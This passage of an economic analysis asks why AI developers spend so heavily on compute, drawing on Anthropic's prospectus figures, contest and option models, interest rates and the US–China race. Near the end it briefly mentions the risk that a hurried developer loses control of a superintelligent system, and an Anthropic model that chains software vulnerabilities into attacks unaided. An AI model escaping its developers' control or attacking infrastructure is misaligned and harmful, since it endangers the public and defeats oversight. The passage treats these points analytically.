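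He compared the result to a Cournot equilibrium. In Cournot's model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on total output. In equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its output while the others keep theirs the same.

Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 20 to produce. If a firm produces *q* units and its rivals produce a total of *Y*, its profit is (80 − *Y* − *q*) · *q*, which is highest when *q* = (80 − *Y*)/2. With *n* equal firms, each produces 80/(*n* + 1).

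| Number of firms | Output of each | Price | Profit of each before training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 256 |
| 9 | 8 | 28 | 64 |

If training a competitive model costs 300, three firms each earn 400 before that cost and keep 100. A fourth firm would cut each firm's earnings to 256 and lose 44, so it stays out.

The model suits AI in that developers order capacity in advance. If they all had spare capacity and sold identical products, each could win the whole market by slightly undercutting the others, and even two firms would push the price down to cost.

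The calculation's weak point is that it treats the training cost of 300 as fixed. Amodei himself said that companies would compete to push their research budgets up. If a better model wins customers, firms are competing for the 400 that each earns before training. They could spend all of it on research, as bidders in an all-pay auction do on average, leaving an expected profit of zero. A Cournot equilibrium explains why prices can stay above the cost of serving customers, but it doesn't guarantee a profit after research.

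Cheaper chips also affect spending differently if revenue and margins set it. If customers' price elasticity *ε* is constant and compute is the only serving cost, Cournot firms charge a fixed multiple of their compute cost. Halving the price of compute therefore halves the price of AI, and the bill for serving customers rises if *ε* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In a pure contest for a fixed prize, the bill would stay the same.

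### The danger of ordering too much

At the start of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said he could order $1 trillion a year of compute on that basis, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. He expected extremely capable AI within a year or two but was much less sure how soon customers would pay for it, so he planned for revenue in the hundreds of billions.

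Revenue of $800 billion would ruin the developer in this example only because it commits all its expected revenue to compute. At the ratio in Amodei's first example, a developer expecting $1 trillion would order about $667 billion of compute. Revenue of $800 billion would cover that order, but $250 billion would not.

Sundar Pichai's view that underinvesting is the greater risk makes sense for Alphabet, which has other profits and other uses for spare chips. Anthropic has less protection against overbuilding, and a large loss could end the company. Suppose each dollar of unused capacity therefore does Anthropic $4 of harm, the same as each dollar of missing capacity. It would then do best to build until it has a 50% chance of having enough. If each dollar of unused capacity did only $1 of harm, it would do best to build until that chance reached 80%.

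Amodei also asked whether there was much more to gain from $1 trillion a year of compute than from $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel replied. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. The risk of bankruptcy therefore limits the race in a way that the basic contest models leave out. Even so, Amodei described Anthropic's purchases as comparable to those of the biggest companies.

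### What the accounts show

Annualised revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts Anthropic's at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's at about $81 billion by the end of October. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that this was $10 billion more than a month earlier. That is growth of 14% in a month, or almost fivefold a year if sustained. Even at that rate, Anthropic's annualised revenue would pass $100 billion by the end of 2026, more than ten times its level a year earlier.

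OpenAI's more recent revenue is less certain. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Dylan Patel (not the interviewer) put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at about $100 billion in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, puts Anthropic's at $65 billion that month, which would leave OpenAI with around $35 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported accounts showing that OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025. Anthropic's operating loss that year was more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

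Anthropic's position then improved quickly. The table uses figures from the company's share prospectus, as reported by Sacra and Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The compute costs for the first two quarters follow from the published totals and ratios.

| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
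| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure, including training | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but about $94 billion of that was a non-cash charge, mainly from a rise in the value of its convertible notes. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash.

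In early 2025 Anthropic earned only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). In the second and third quarters of 2026 it earned more than the $1.50 per dollar in Amodei's example. It still made an operating loss in the third quarter because its other costs, which the example excludes, came to $7.7 billion. These included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

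Research seems to take more than half of Anthropic's compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, a gross margin of 85%. Total compute and infrastructure cost about $8.9 billion, so at least 73% of it went to something other than serving paying customers, presumably mostly research. (Kahn puts research compute at $9.7 billion, but that is more than the total and probably covers the whole research budget.) Since 73% is below 85%, Anthropic passed Amodei's test for covering its compute bill. A share this high is also to be expected in a fast-growing market, where this year's research pays off through next year's larger sales.

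The third quarter fits Amodei's account less well. In his example, a developer that orders too little compute makes a larger profit because its research has to shrink. Anthropic instead bought more compute at a high price. It blamed its loss partly on $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of this compute.

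Anthropic's long-term orders are well below the $1 trillion a year that Amodei warned against. Its purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, but EconoTimes reports that only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and other costs stayed near their third-quarter level, excluding the donation charges, the company would fall about $12 billion short over those months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments to draw on.

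The payments then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so revenue would have to grow by about 45% just to cover them. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, while many of its customers can cut their usage with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contractually committed to only $13.8 billion of future revenue, according to Sacra.

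### Demand for cloud computing

Pichai also defended Alphabet's spending at a summit in India in February 2026, citing rising demand for Google Cloud as evidence that the investment was already paying off, Fortune reported. This is a more ordinary argument than his 2024 warning about the risk of underinvesting.

But some of that demand comes from other AI developers. Rijo reports that Anthropic alone has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud. A developer that rents chips because it fears its rivals adds as much to cloud revenue as one that rents them to serve paying customers. Full data centres therefore show that Alphabet can rent out what it builds, but the revenue is secure only if its tenants can keep paying. Anthropic's sales to businesses are better evidence of demand for AI itself.

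### Whether the next model is a cost of rivalry

Patel objected that treating each model as a separate profitable investment is misleading. A developer can charge well above cost only while its model is better than the alternatives. If it stopped training new models, it might make money for two months and then lose its margin. Training the next model is therefore part of the cost of staying in business for as long as rivals keep improving.

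Amodei accepted that training the next model is a large part of a frontier developer's business, but said that training costs would eventually level off and that high entry costs and differences between models would protect margins. When Patel said this still required endless algorithmic progress, Amodei disagreed and pointed again to industries with a few profitable firms. He conceded that if AI models learned to build other models, the ability to build models could spread throughout the economy.

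Some evidence from 2026 supports each of them. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models had become less impressive compared with its rivals'. Sacra observes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Yet Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% that quarter, and price cuts and contractual discounts reduced it by only about $600 million. *Anthropic* (2026), a report by the data company PitchBook, argues that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to 12 months but that the cost of switching suppliers lasts. Falling behind temporarily therefore seems to slow a developer's growth before it drives away existing customers, though one quarter is a short test and provides little evidence about a developer that stopped training altogether.

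Logarithmic returns are a better reason to expect profits than Amodei's point about levelling off. A limit on what the economy can afford would stop training costs from growing, but perhaps only after they had eliminated profit margins. If extra compute improves a model only slightly, developers have little reason to outspend one another, but only if customers don't abandon a model that is slightly worse.

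Patel's objection undermines the single-model example. The $2 billion profit is little evidence that the company is profitable if it has to train a $10 billion successor to keep its customers. But a company can make money despite a recurring cost, just as a newspaper can even though it has to produce a new edition every day. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its entire compute bill, including training, by about $7.3 billion.

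Revenue can therefore pay for the next model even if rivalry is why companies train it so soon. Anthropic's prospectus suggests rivalry is at least part of the reason. According to Mowshowitz, the company claims it will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

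## The case that developers are betting on transformative AI

A developer that expects AI systems to build their own successors might spend heavily even if it had no rivals and its customers paid little today. If transformative AI would bring its owner trillions of dollars, a slightly better chance of building it would be worth many billions.

### The value of a small chance

Suppose the prize, meaning the value of all the profit that transformative AI would bring, is $10 trillion. Spending $100 billion breaks even if it adds one percentage point to the developer's chance of capturing the prize, because 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion. This assumes that the winner keeps everything and receives it at once. More generally, the most a developer should pay is

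Δ*p* · *s* · *W* / (1 + *r*)^*T*,

where Δ*p* is the probability that the spending adds, *W* is the size of the prize, *s* is the share of it that the developer keeps, *T* is the number of years until it arrives and *r* is the annual return that investors require. The table uses a required return of 10%.

| Added chance | Share kept | Years until arrival | Most the developer should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
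| 1 point | 100% | 0 | $100 billion |
| 1 point | 100% | 10 | $39 billion |
| 1 point | 50% | 10 | $19 billion |
| ½ point | 50% | 10 | $10 billion |
| 5 points | 50% | 10 | $96 billion |

A ten-year wait, half the share and half the added chance together reduce the value of the bet by 90%. With a ten-year wait alone, the original $100 billion is worth $74 billion today if the required return is 3% a year, but only $16 billion if it is 20%.

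The hardest input to estimate is Δ*p*, which is how much the spending raises a developer's chance of capturing the prize, not the chance that transformative AI arrives. If a developer has a 30% chance of capturing the prize and would still have 30% after spending another $100 billion, the money is wasted however large the prize is. If one executive thought the spending would add five percentage points and another thought it would add half a point, they would disagree tenfold about the right budget, and neither could prove the other wrong.

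The bet can justify only a limited amount of spending, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If each percentage point of probability is worth $100 billion, a $10 trillion prize can justify at most $10 trillion of spending in total. The four largest American cloud companies are spending around $550 billion on AI in 2026, which the bet alone would justify only if that spending raised the chance of success by at least 5.5 percentage points. On the same basis, spending $1 trillion a year for ten years would have to raise the chance from zero to 100%. Ordinary revenue can cover part of the cost, so the bet doesn't have to justify all of it.

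Spending more can also bring the prize forward. A 20% chance of receiving $10 trillion in ten years is worth about $770 billion today at a required return of 10%. The same chance of receiving it in nine years is worth about $850 billion. A developer would therefore pay up to $77 billion to get there a year sooner, even if it had no competitors.

### Estimates of the prize

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). A total addressable market is the annual revenue a company would have if it made every sale in its market. Anthropic reportedly counted all the work AI models could do, a total equal to about a quarter of the world's economic output. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had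 earlier estimated its own market at $28.5 trillion.

These figures are for revenue in a single year, whereas the $10 trillion prize is the value of a long stream of profits. If investors pay 25 times a company's annual profit, a company worth $10 trillion has to earn $400 billion a year. With a profit margin of 40%, that takes $1 trillion of annual sales. This is about 3% of the market that Anthropic reportedly claims, but more than 40% of last year's revenue of all listed American technology companies, which The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* puts at $2.4 trillion.

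The value of the work AI could do is also higher than what AI companies could charge for it. Suppose an AI system can do a job for $10 that now costs $100 in wages. A monopolist might charge almost $100, but competing developers could push the price towards $10, and customers would keep most of the gain. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Nolan that cheap open-source systems adapted to particular industries could reduce Anthropic's share. He expected professional investors to treat the $30 trillion as a mission statement and to forecast revenue over about five years instead. Uber's 2019 claim to a $6 trillion market, which counted all the world's travel by car and public transport, is an unflattering precedent. Anthropic also has an interest in a high figure. The Standard's *Anthropic expected to tell investors it sees over US$30 trillion* pointed out that it would help to justify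 the company's valuation and its heavy spending on infrastructure.

Amodei's forecasts are more about the technology than the company's share of the gains. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that if performance keeps improving with compute for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks AI that can do most cognitive tasks far better than people could produce extremely rapid economic growth. *W* could then be enormous and arrive soon, but *s* could still be small, and he also discusses taxing AI companies to support people who lose their jobs.

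### Why current revenue reveals little about the bet

A bet with one chance in ten of success will usually fail, so disappointing revenue doesn't prove that it was a mistake. High revenue is only weak evidence that the bet was right, because AI could be a good ordinary business without becoming transformative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that transformative AI is near, and that the chance of fast revenue growth is 60% if it is near and 50% if it isn't. After seeing fast growth, the developer should raise its estimate only from 10% to about 12%. It would learn more from testing whether larger models can do AI research unaided.

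Share prices are no better as evidence of a bet. In October 2026, investors expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index trade on average at 34 times their past year's earnings and 25 times forecast earnings (Fortune, 2026). At those multiples, the expected valuation would require an annual profit of $44 billion to $70 billion. Anthropic reportedly hopes for sales of almost $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, so it would need a profit margin of 22% to 35% on those sales. That is ambitious, but it doesn't require AI to transform the economy.

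The argument's weakness is that it doesn't depend on a developer's accounts, so a developer could use it to excuse almost any loss. Revenue still matters because it helps fund the bet, and a developer that goes bankrupt before transformative AI arrives can't profit from it.

### Paying in stages

A developer can bet in stages, training one model and seeing how much it has improved before deciding whether to pay for a larger one. Economists call this an option, meaning a right to continue without an obligation.

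Suppose three successive models cost $10 billion, $30 billion and $100 billion. The first has a 40% chance of giving promising results. If it does, the second has a 50% chance of doing so too. If both do, the third has a 50% chance of bringing a prize of $1 trillion. The overall chance of success is 10%, so the expected prize is $100 billion.

A developer that had to commit the full $140 billion at the start would expect to lose $40 billion. If it can stop after a poor result, it always pays $10 billion, then another $30 billion with 40% probability and another $100 billion with 20% probability, so its expected cost is $42 billion and its expected profit is $58 billion. The right to stop is therefore worth $98 billion, nearly as much as the expected prize.

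This works only if each model is informative about the next one and the developer is free to leave. If the developer had to sign non-cancellable contracts at the start for half the cost of the second and third models, its expected profit would fall from $58 billion to $9 billion.

Anthropic's contracts vary in this respect. Its payments to SpaceX for compute could reach $3.1 billion a month and $120.5 billion in total by 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Leaving at the full rate would cost Anthropic about $9 billion. SpaceX could also withdraw just when Anthropic needed the chips. Anthropic's contracts with minimum payments are more expensive to leave. It might resell unwanted capacity, but if poor results had discouraged the whole industry, other developers would be selling too. The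 option argument therefore explains paying for the next model better than it explains promising to pay for compute years ahead. Those promises make more sense if the developer expects to use the capacity to serve customers anyway, or fears that rivals will take it.

Staging can also give developers a reason to wait. A developer that could learn from someone else's $10 billion model for free would have no reason to train its own, unless being late reduced its chance of winning.

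### How much a planner would invest

The research group Epoch AI has tried to calculate how much investment in AI would be worthwhile for the world as a whole. In its model, described in *GATE* (2025), a single planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, compute, and research into better chips and algorithms. More compute for training and inference automates a larger share of work tasks. AI systems then add to the labour force, output grows, and the planner can reinvest part of the increase. The planner divides output to maximise a typical household's benefit from consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

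*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, the best investment in AI for the model's planner in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner gains a great deal by automating their work sooner. The investment comes long before most of the benefit, as in a bet on transformative AI. In the simulations, annual growth can exceed 20% once AI can do just 30% of tasks.

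Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version. The planner initially sees a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, updates this belief as results arrive, and undervalues the returns to AI research because some of the benefits go to others. Investment still starts at about 15% of world output. By comparison, TrendForce's high estimate of cloud companies' 2026 capital expenditure, $957 billion, is about 0.8% of world output.

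Potlogea and Ho think the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they say this must be weighed against the harm AI might do. They can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than in the model. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI called the model's immediate jump in investment unrealistic and advised against treating the outputs as precise predictions. Sceptics object that the model leaves out the slow adoption of new technology and the robots that manual work would need. It also assumes by default that enough compute and innovation can eventually automate any task, which is much of what the sceptics dispute. Some AI researchers find the model too conservative, because it doesn't allow AI systems to improve themselves rapidly without more chips.

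The main difficulty in using GATE to explain why developers spend is that its planner counts every gain to households, while a developer counts only what customers pay it. The cautious version of GATE reduces the perceived returns to research, but it doesn't model competition that lowers the price of running AI. GATE therefore supports the claim that a single decision-maker with no rivals could have good reason to invest more than companies do now, but it can't establish that any developer would earn back $1 trillion, let alone $25 trillion.

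### What interest rates reveal

Expectations of transformative AI should affect bond prices as well as technology companies. People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who think AI might kill everyone also have less reason to save. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that either expectation would raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first set out the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

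A standard formula for the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *m*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *γ* measures how much they want to keep consumption steady, and *m* is the annual risk of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

A small chance of such growth affects interest rates much less than certainty does. Under these assumptions, a bond that pays $1 in 30 years costs 41 cents today if growth stays at 2%. If growth is certain to jump to 30% after 15 years, the bond costs less than 1 cent, because people will be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them. With a 10% chance of the jump, the bond costs 37 cents and the interest rate rises only from 3% to 3.3%. With a 50% chance, the rate is 5.3%.

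Low rates are therefore evidence against a widespread belief that transformative AI is likely, but they provide almost no evidence either way about a belief that it has a one-in-ten chance. Believing in a one-in-ten chance may be enough for a developer to justify its spending. Cape Fear Advisors put the yield on US Treasury bonds at about 5% in late October 2026. If investors expect inflation of 2% to 3%, the real rate is also 2% to 3%, which gives no sign that they confidently expect growth of 30% a year.

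Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that economic growth "is not really one thing". One way to develop this point is to suppose that growth comes mainly as new products, such as treatments that add decades to people's lives. People might then save more today to afford them, and interest rates wouldn't have to rise.

Developers' executives may also disagree with bond investors about whether transformative AI is coming. In that case, low interest rates make the bet more attractive to the executives, because they can borrow cheaply from people who don't expect transformative AI.

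### A developer with no competitors

We can distinguish this view from rivalry by asking whether a developer would spend as much without competitors. A lone bidder in an all-pay auction wins with a token bid, but a lone developer betting on transformative AI would keep spending because it would still have to solve the technical problem.

A simple model combines the two motives. Suppose that when developers spend a total of *X*, the chance that one of them builds transformative AI is *X*/(*X* + *K*), where *K* is the total spending at which that chance is 50%. Each developer's chance of being first is its own spending divided by *X* + *K*. This is a Tullock contest in which everyone may fail. If the prize is worth *W*, a lone developer does best by spending √(*WK*) − *K*. The table shows the results for an illustrative *W* of $10 trillion and *K* of $2.5 trillion.

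| Developers | Total spending | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One | $2.5 trillion | 50% |
| Two, and the first keeps everything | $4.3 trillion | 63% |
| Three, and the first keeps everything | $5.2 trillion | 68% |
| Two, and they share the gains equally | $1.0 trillion | 29% |

In this example, a lone developer spends $2.5 trillion pursuing the prize. Three rivals racing to be first together spend $2.7 trillion more. The extra spending raises the chance of success by only 18 percentage points, because much of it serves to take the prize from another developer.

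If both developers benefit equally whichever one succeeds, competition instead lowers their total spending below what a lone developer would spend. Each bears the full cost of its own spending but gets only half of the resulting gain, so it would rather let the other pay. A belief in transformative AI therefore produces a race only if developers expect whoever builds it first to keep most of the gains. Recursive self-improvement is one reason to expect this, since a small lead might grow too quickly for anyone to catch up.

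Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a similar race among households. Each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, so households accept lower returns on productive investments to be relatively wealthy at that moment. In the model, interest rates rise well before the technology exists, to between 10% and 16% in the main scenarios, compared with about 3% without this competition.

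In this model, a lone developer buys more compute when the price falls, but its total spending can rise or fall. In the example, the developer spends $2.5 trillion at the original price. It would spend $2.1 trillion if compute were twice as expensive, which would make *K* $5 trillion, and $2.3 trillion if compute were half the original price. A lower price raises spending as long as the bet is more likely to fail than to succeed. Once success is more likely, further spending adds less, and the developer keeps part of the saving.

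Every frontier developer has competitors, so nobody can run the test directly. Anthropic's statements suggest that rivals affect its pace. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a commitment to bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes a September 2026 passage in which Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". A lone developer interested only in the prize would have no reason to want a slower pace, because delay makes the prize less valuable. But Amodei's stated reason for slowing down is safety, and Karpf thinks this concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. A slower pace might not reduce total spending, since a developer could spend the same amount over more years.

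## Whether governments are racing too

Anthropic is willing to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does, and part of that industry is in China. If the American and Chinese governments are racing too, they could keep demand for training high even when companies would prefer to cut back. A government can raise demand by paying for compute, guaranteeing loans, buying AI services, or relaxing the rules on power and building permits. It can also restrict a rival's access to chips, which may change what both countries spend without costing much public money.

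### What the two governments pay

In July 2026 China's top economic planning agency forecast 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mostly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). A month earlier, Virata's *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (2026) reported that China was preparing a state-backed investment of about 2 trillion yuan, which may overlap with the larger figure. The state-backed investment may not all be public money either, because The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) lists private investors and corporations alongside government bonds and state policy banks as funding sources for the wider infrastructure programme.

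The American government mostly supports chipmakers rather than AI developers. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, cites up to $6.6 billion for the Arizona factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The government is also a customer of AI developers. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each.

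| Commitment | Total, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| China: all investment in computing networks, 2026–2030 | 589 | 118 |
| China: reported state-backed plan, June 2026 | 295 | 59 if spread over five years |
| United States: grants for TSMC's Arizona factories, 2024 | up to 6.6 | – |
| United States: defence contracts with four developers, July 2025 | up to 0.8 | – |
| Four largest American technology companies: capital expenditure, 2026 | 720–740 | 720–740 |

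Even if the Chinese government paid the entire $118 billion a year, it would spend about a sixth as much as four American companies. The maximum grant to TSMC is less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Späth reports that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

Gulf governments may be a more important source of money for American developers than Washington is. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. The country's state-backed fund MGX is a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. Such investments may be made for a financial return, so they aren't necessarily evidence of a national race.

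### Guarantees, purchases and permits

A government loan guarantee can support much more investment than it costs. Suppose a lender wants an expected return of 5% on a one-year, $10 billion loan to a data-centre company, and thinks there is a 10% chance the company will repay nothing. The lender has to charge about 17% interest. If a government promises to pay 80% of the debt after a default, the lender can charge about 7%. The guarantee costs the government about $0.9 billion on average, but the government pays nothing unless the company defaults, so comparisons of public spending can leave it out. Chinese policy banks can have a similar effect by lending on easier terms than commercial banks would.

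Government purchases mostly add to demand for inference. Späth reports that the American military's Maven system, which used Anthropic's Claude to help select targets in Iran, processed about 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) on its busiest day. That is roughly as much as 80,000 heavy civilian users would use. This is a small amount for a company with a large consumer business, though a military customer may pay more for a better model than civilians would.

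Faster permits can raise spending without changing anyone's motives. A company that wants to spend $10 billion on a data centre but can get only half the electricity it needs may be able to spend only $5 billion this year. *Winning the Race* (2025), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, recommends quicker environmental reviews and the use of federal land for data centres and power plants. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes how China is directing data centres to regions with abundant wind and solar power, such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang. Once companies can get enough electricity, cheaper power, like cheaper chips, leaves total spending unchanged in a pure contest.

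### The case for a national race

The AI Action Plan presents AI as a race for global dominance, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. In this version of the race, exports and widespread use matter as much as having the best model. A government could compete by helping companies sell more AI abroad, which would raise demand for inference more directly than demand for training.

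Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts more weight on the frontier, ranking the capability of the best models above domestic adoption, global distribution and political stability as areas of competition. Anthropic fears that an authoritarian government with the most advanced AI could automate surveillance and repression that now require large numbers of people. It also argues that a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks of a model acquiring it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure.

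Anthropic also expects a lead to reinforce itself. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better training methods. Better models help build their successors and could also speed up research into chips, biotechnology and materials. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter restrictions on China.

The value of such a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. A developer 12 months ahead has twice its rival's capability if some measure of capability doubles every year, and 16 times if it doubles every three months. The lead is decisive only if a country can turn it into a lasting advantage before the other catches up. Anthropic itself says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests there is a finish line.

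Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese developers, which sell cheaper models. It proposes tighter controls on chips, action against distillation (training a model on another model's output) and support for American exports, but not public funding for training. It warns that a close race would push companies to release models faster and with less testing. If its proposals gave the United States a large lead, they might therefore reduce this pressure on American developers, even though Anthropic justifies them by arguing that the country must win.

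### The case against

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that American companies and officials have used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. He also warns that talk of a race could start one if China responded to it. If he is right, American fear of China could increase spending even though China was not racing when the fear began.

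In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. A country that expected to lose might attack before its rival finished, and a hurried developer might lose control of the system. Winning would also concentrate enough power to endanger the winner's own democracy.

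An example shows what their conclusion depends on. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country, losing −100 and mutual restraint 0. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win. Any race, even by one country alone, has a probability *d* of causing a disaster worth −500 to each.

If its rival holds back, a country that races can expect a payoff of 100(1 − *d*) − 500*d*. This is positive when *d* is below one sixth, so the country will race. When *d* is above one sixth, it would rather hold back too. But if its rival is racing, holding back means certain defeat unless there is a disaster, so the country will race at any *d* below 1. A high risk therefore makes a country prefer to hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms. Governments that disagree about whether *d* is 5% or 30% will disagree about whether to race, even if they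 value winning equally.

### Whether China is aiming for the frontier

Chinese policy seems to put more emphasis on using AI than on training the best model. The computing networks are part of the Six Networks programme, which also covers water, power, telecommunications, logistics and underground pipes. Its stated purpose is to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, and the planners expect more investment in pipes (5 trillion yuan) than in computing. Xinhua describes a national marketplace where more than 10,000 businesses can obtain computing services. Anthropic says China's AI+ Initiative gives high priority to integrating AI into the economy and the state.

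China's computing capacity for AI is nevertheless growing very fast. It reached 2,185 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to the same Xinhua report. Developers could use some of it for training, but the best-known recent order is for inference. According to TechNode (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and has no current plans to train on them.

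That order doesn't prove that DeepSeek has given up on the frontier. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training while they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Most likely, Chinese companies are competing at the frontier while their government concentrates on adoption and making its own chips.

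### Different stakes for other countries

Späth argues that only the United States and China are in a first-past-the-post race, in which coming second is a strategic loss that grows over time. Other countries can get most of the military and economic applications they want by adapting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. He cites research finding that these models catch up with the best closed ones within three to six months.

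Späth's two claims are in tension. If other countries can obtain nearly the same capability within months, so can whichever of the two leaders is behind, and coming first may be worth little more than coming second. He answers that compute and skilled researchers are much harder to copy than models. He also says that the catching up could stop if developers found a way to prevent distillation.

For a middle power, keeping pace with the leaders would be very expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a country paid $1 billion for its first run and trained a new model every year, four runs would cost about $23 billion at the slower rate and $60 billion at the faster one. These totals exclude experiments and most staff costs. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost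 nearly $40 billion, though this estimate comes from a consultancy's website and is less reliable than the growth rates.

The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even five would have fewer chips combined than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to a single SpaceX site, Colossus 2. The chips would still be imported. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that about 70% of national AI projects worldwide have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Much of this spending therefore goes to American suppliers and does little to create new competitors for them.

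Running existing models on domestic machines is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that doing this for government and essential services would cost a country between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

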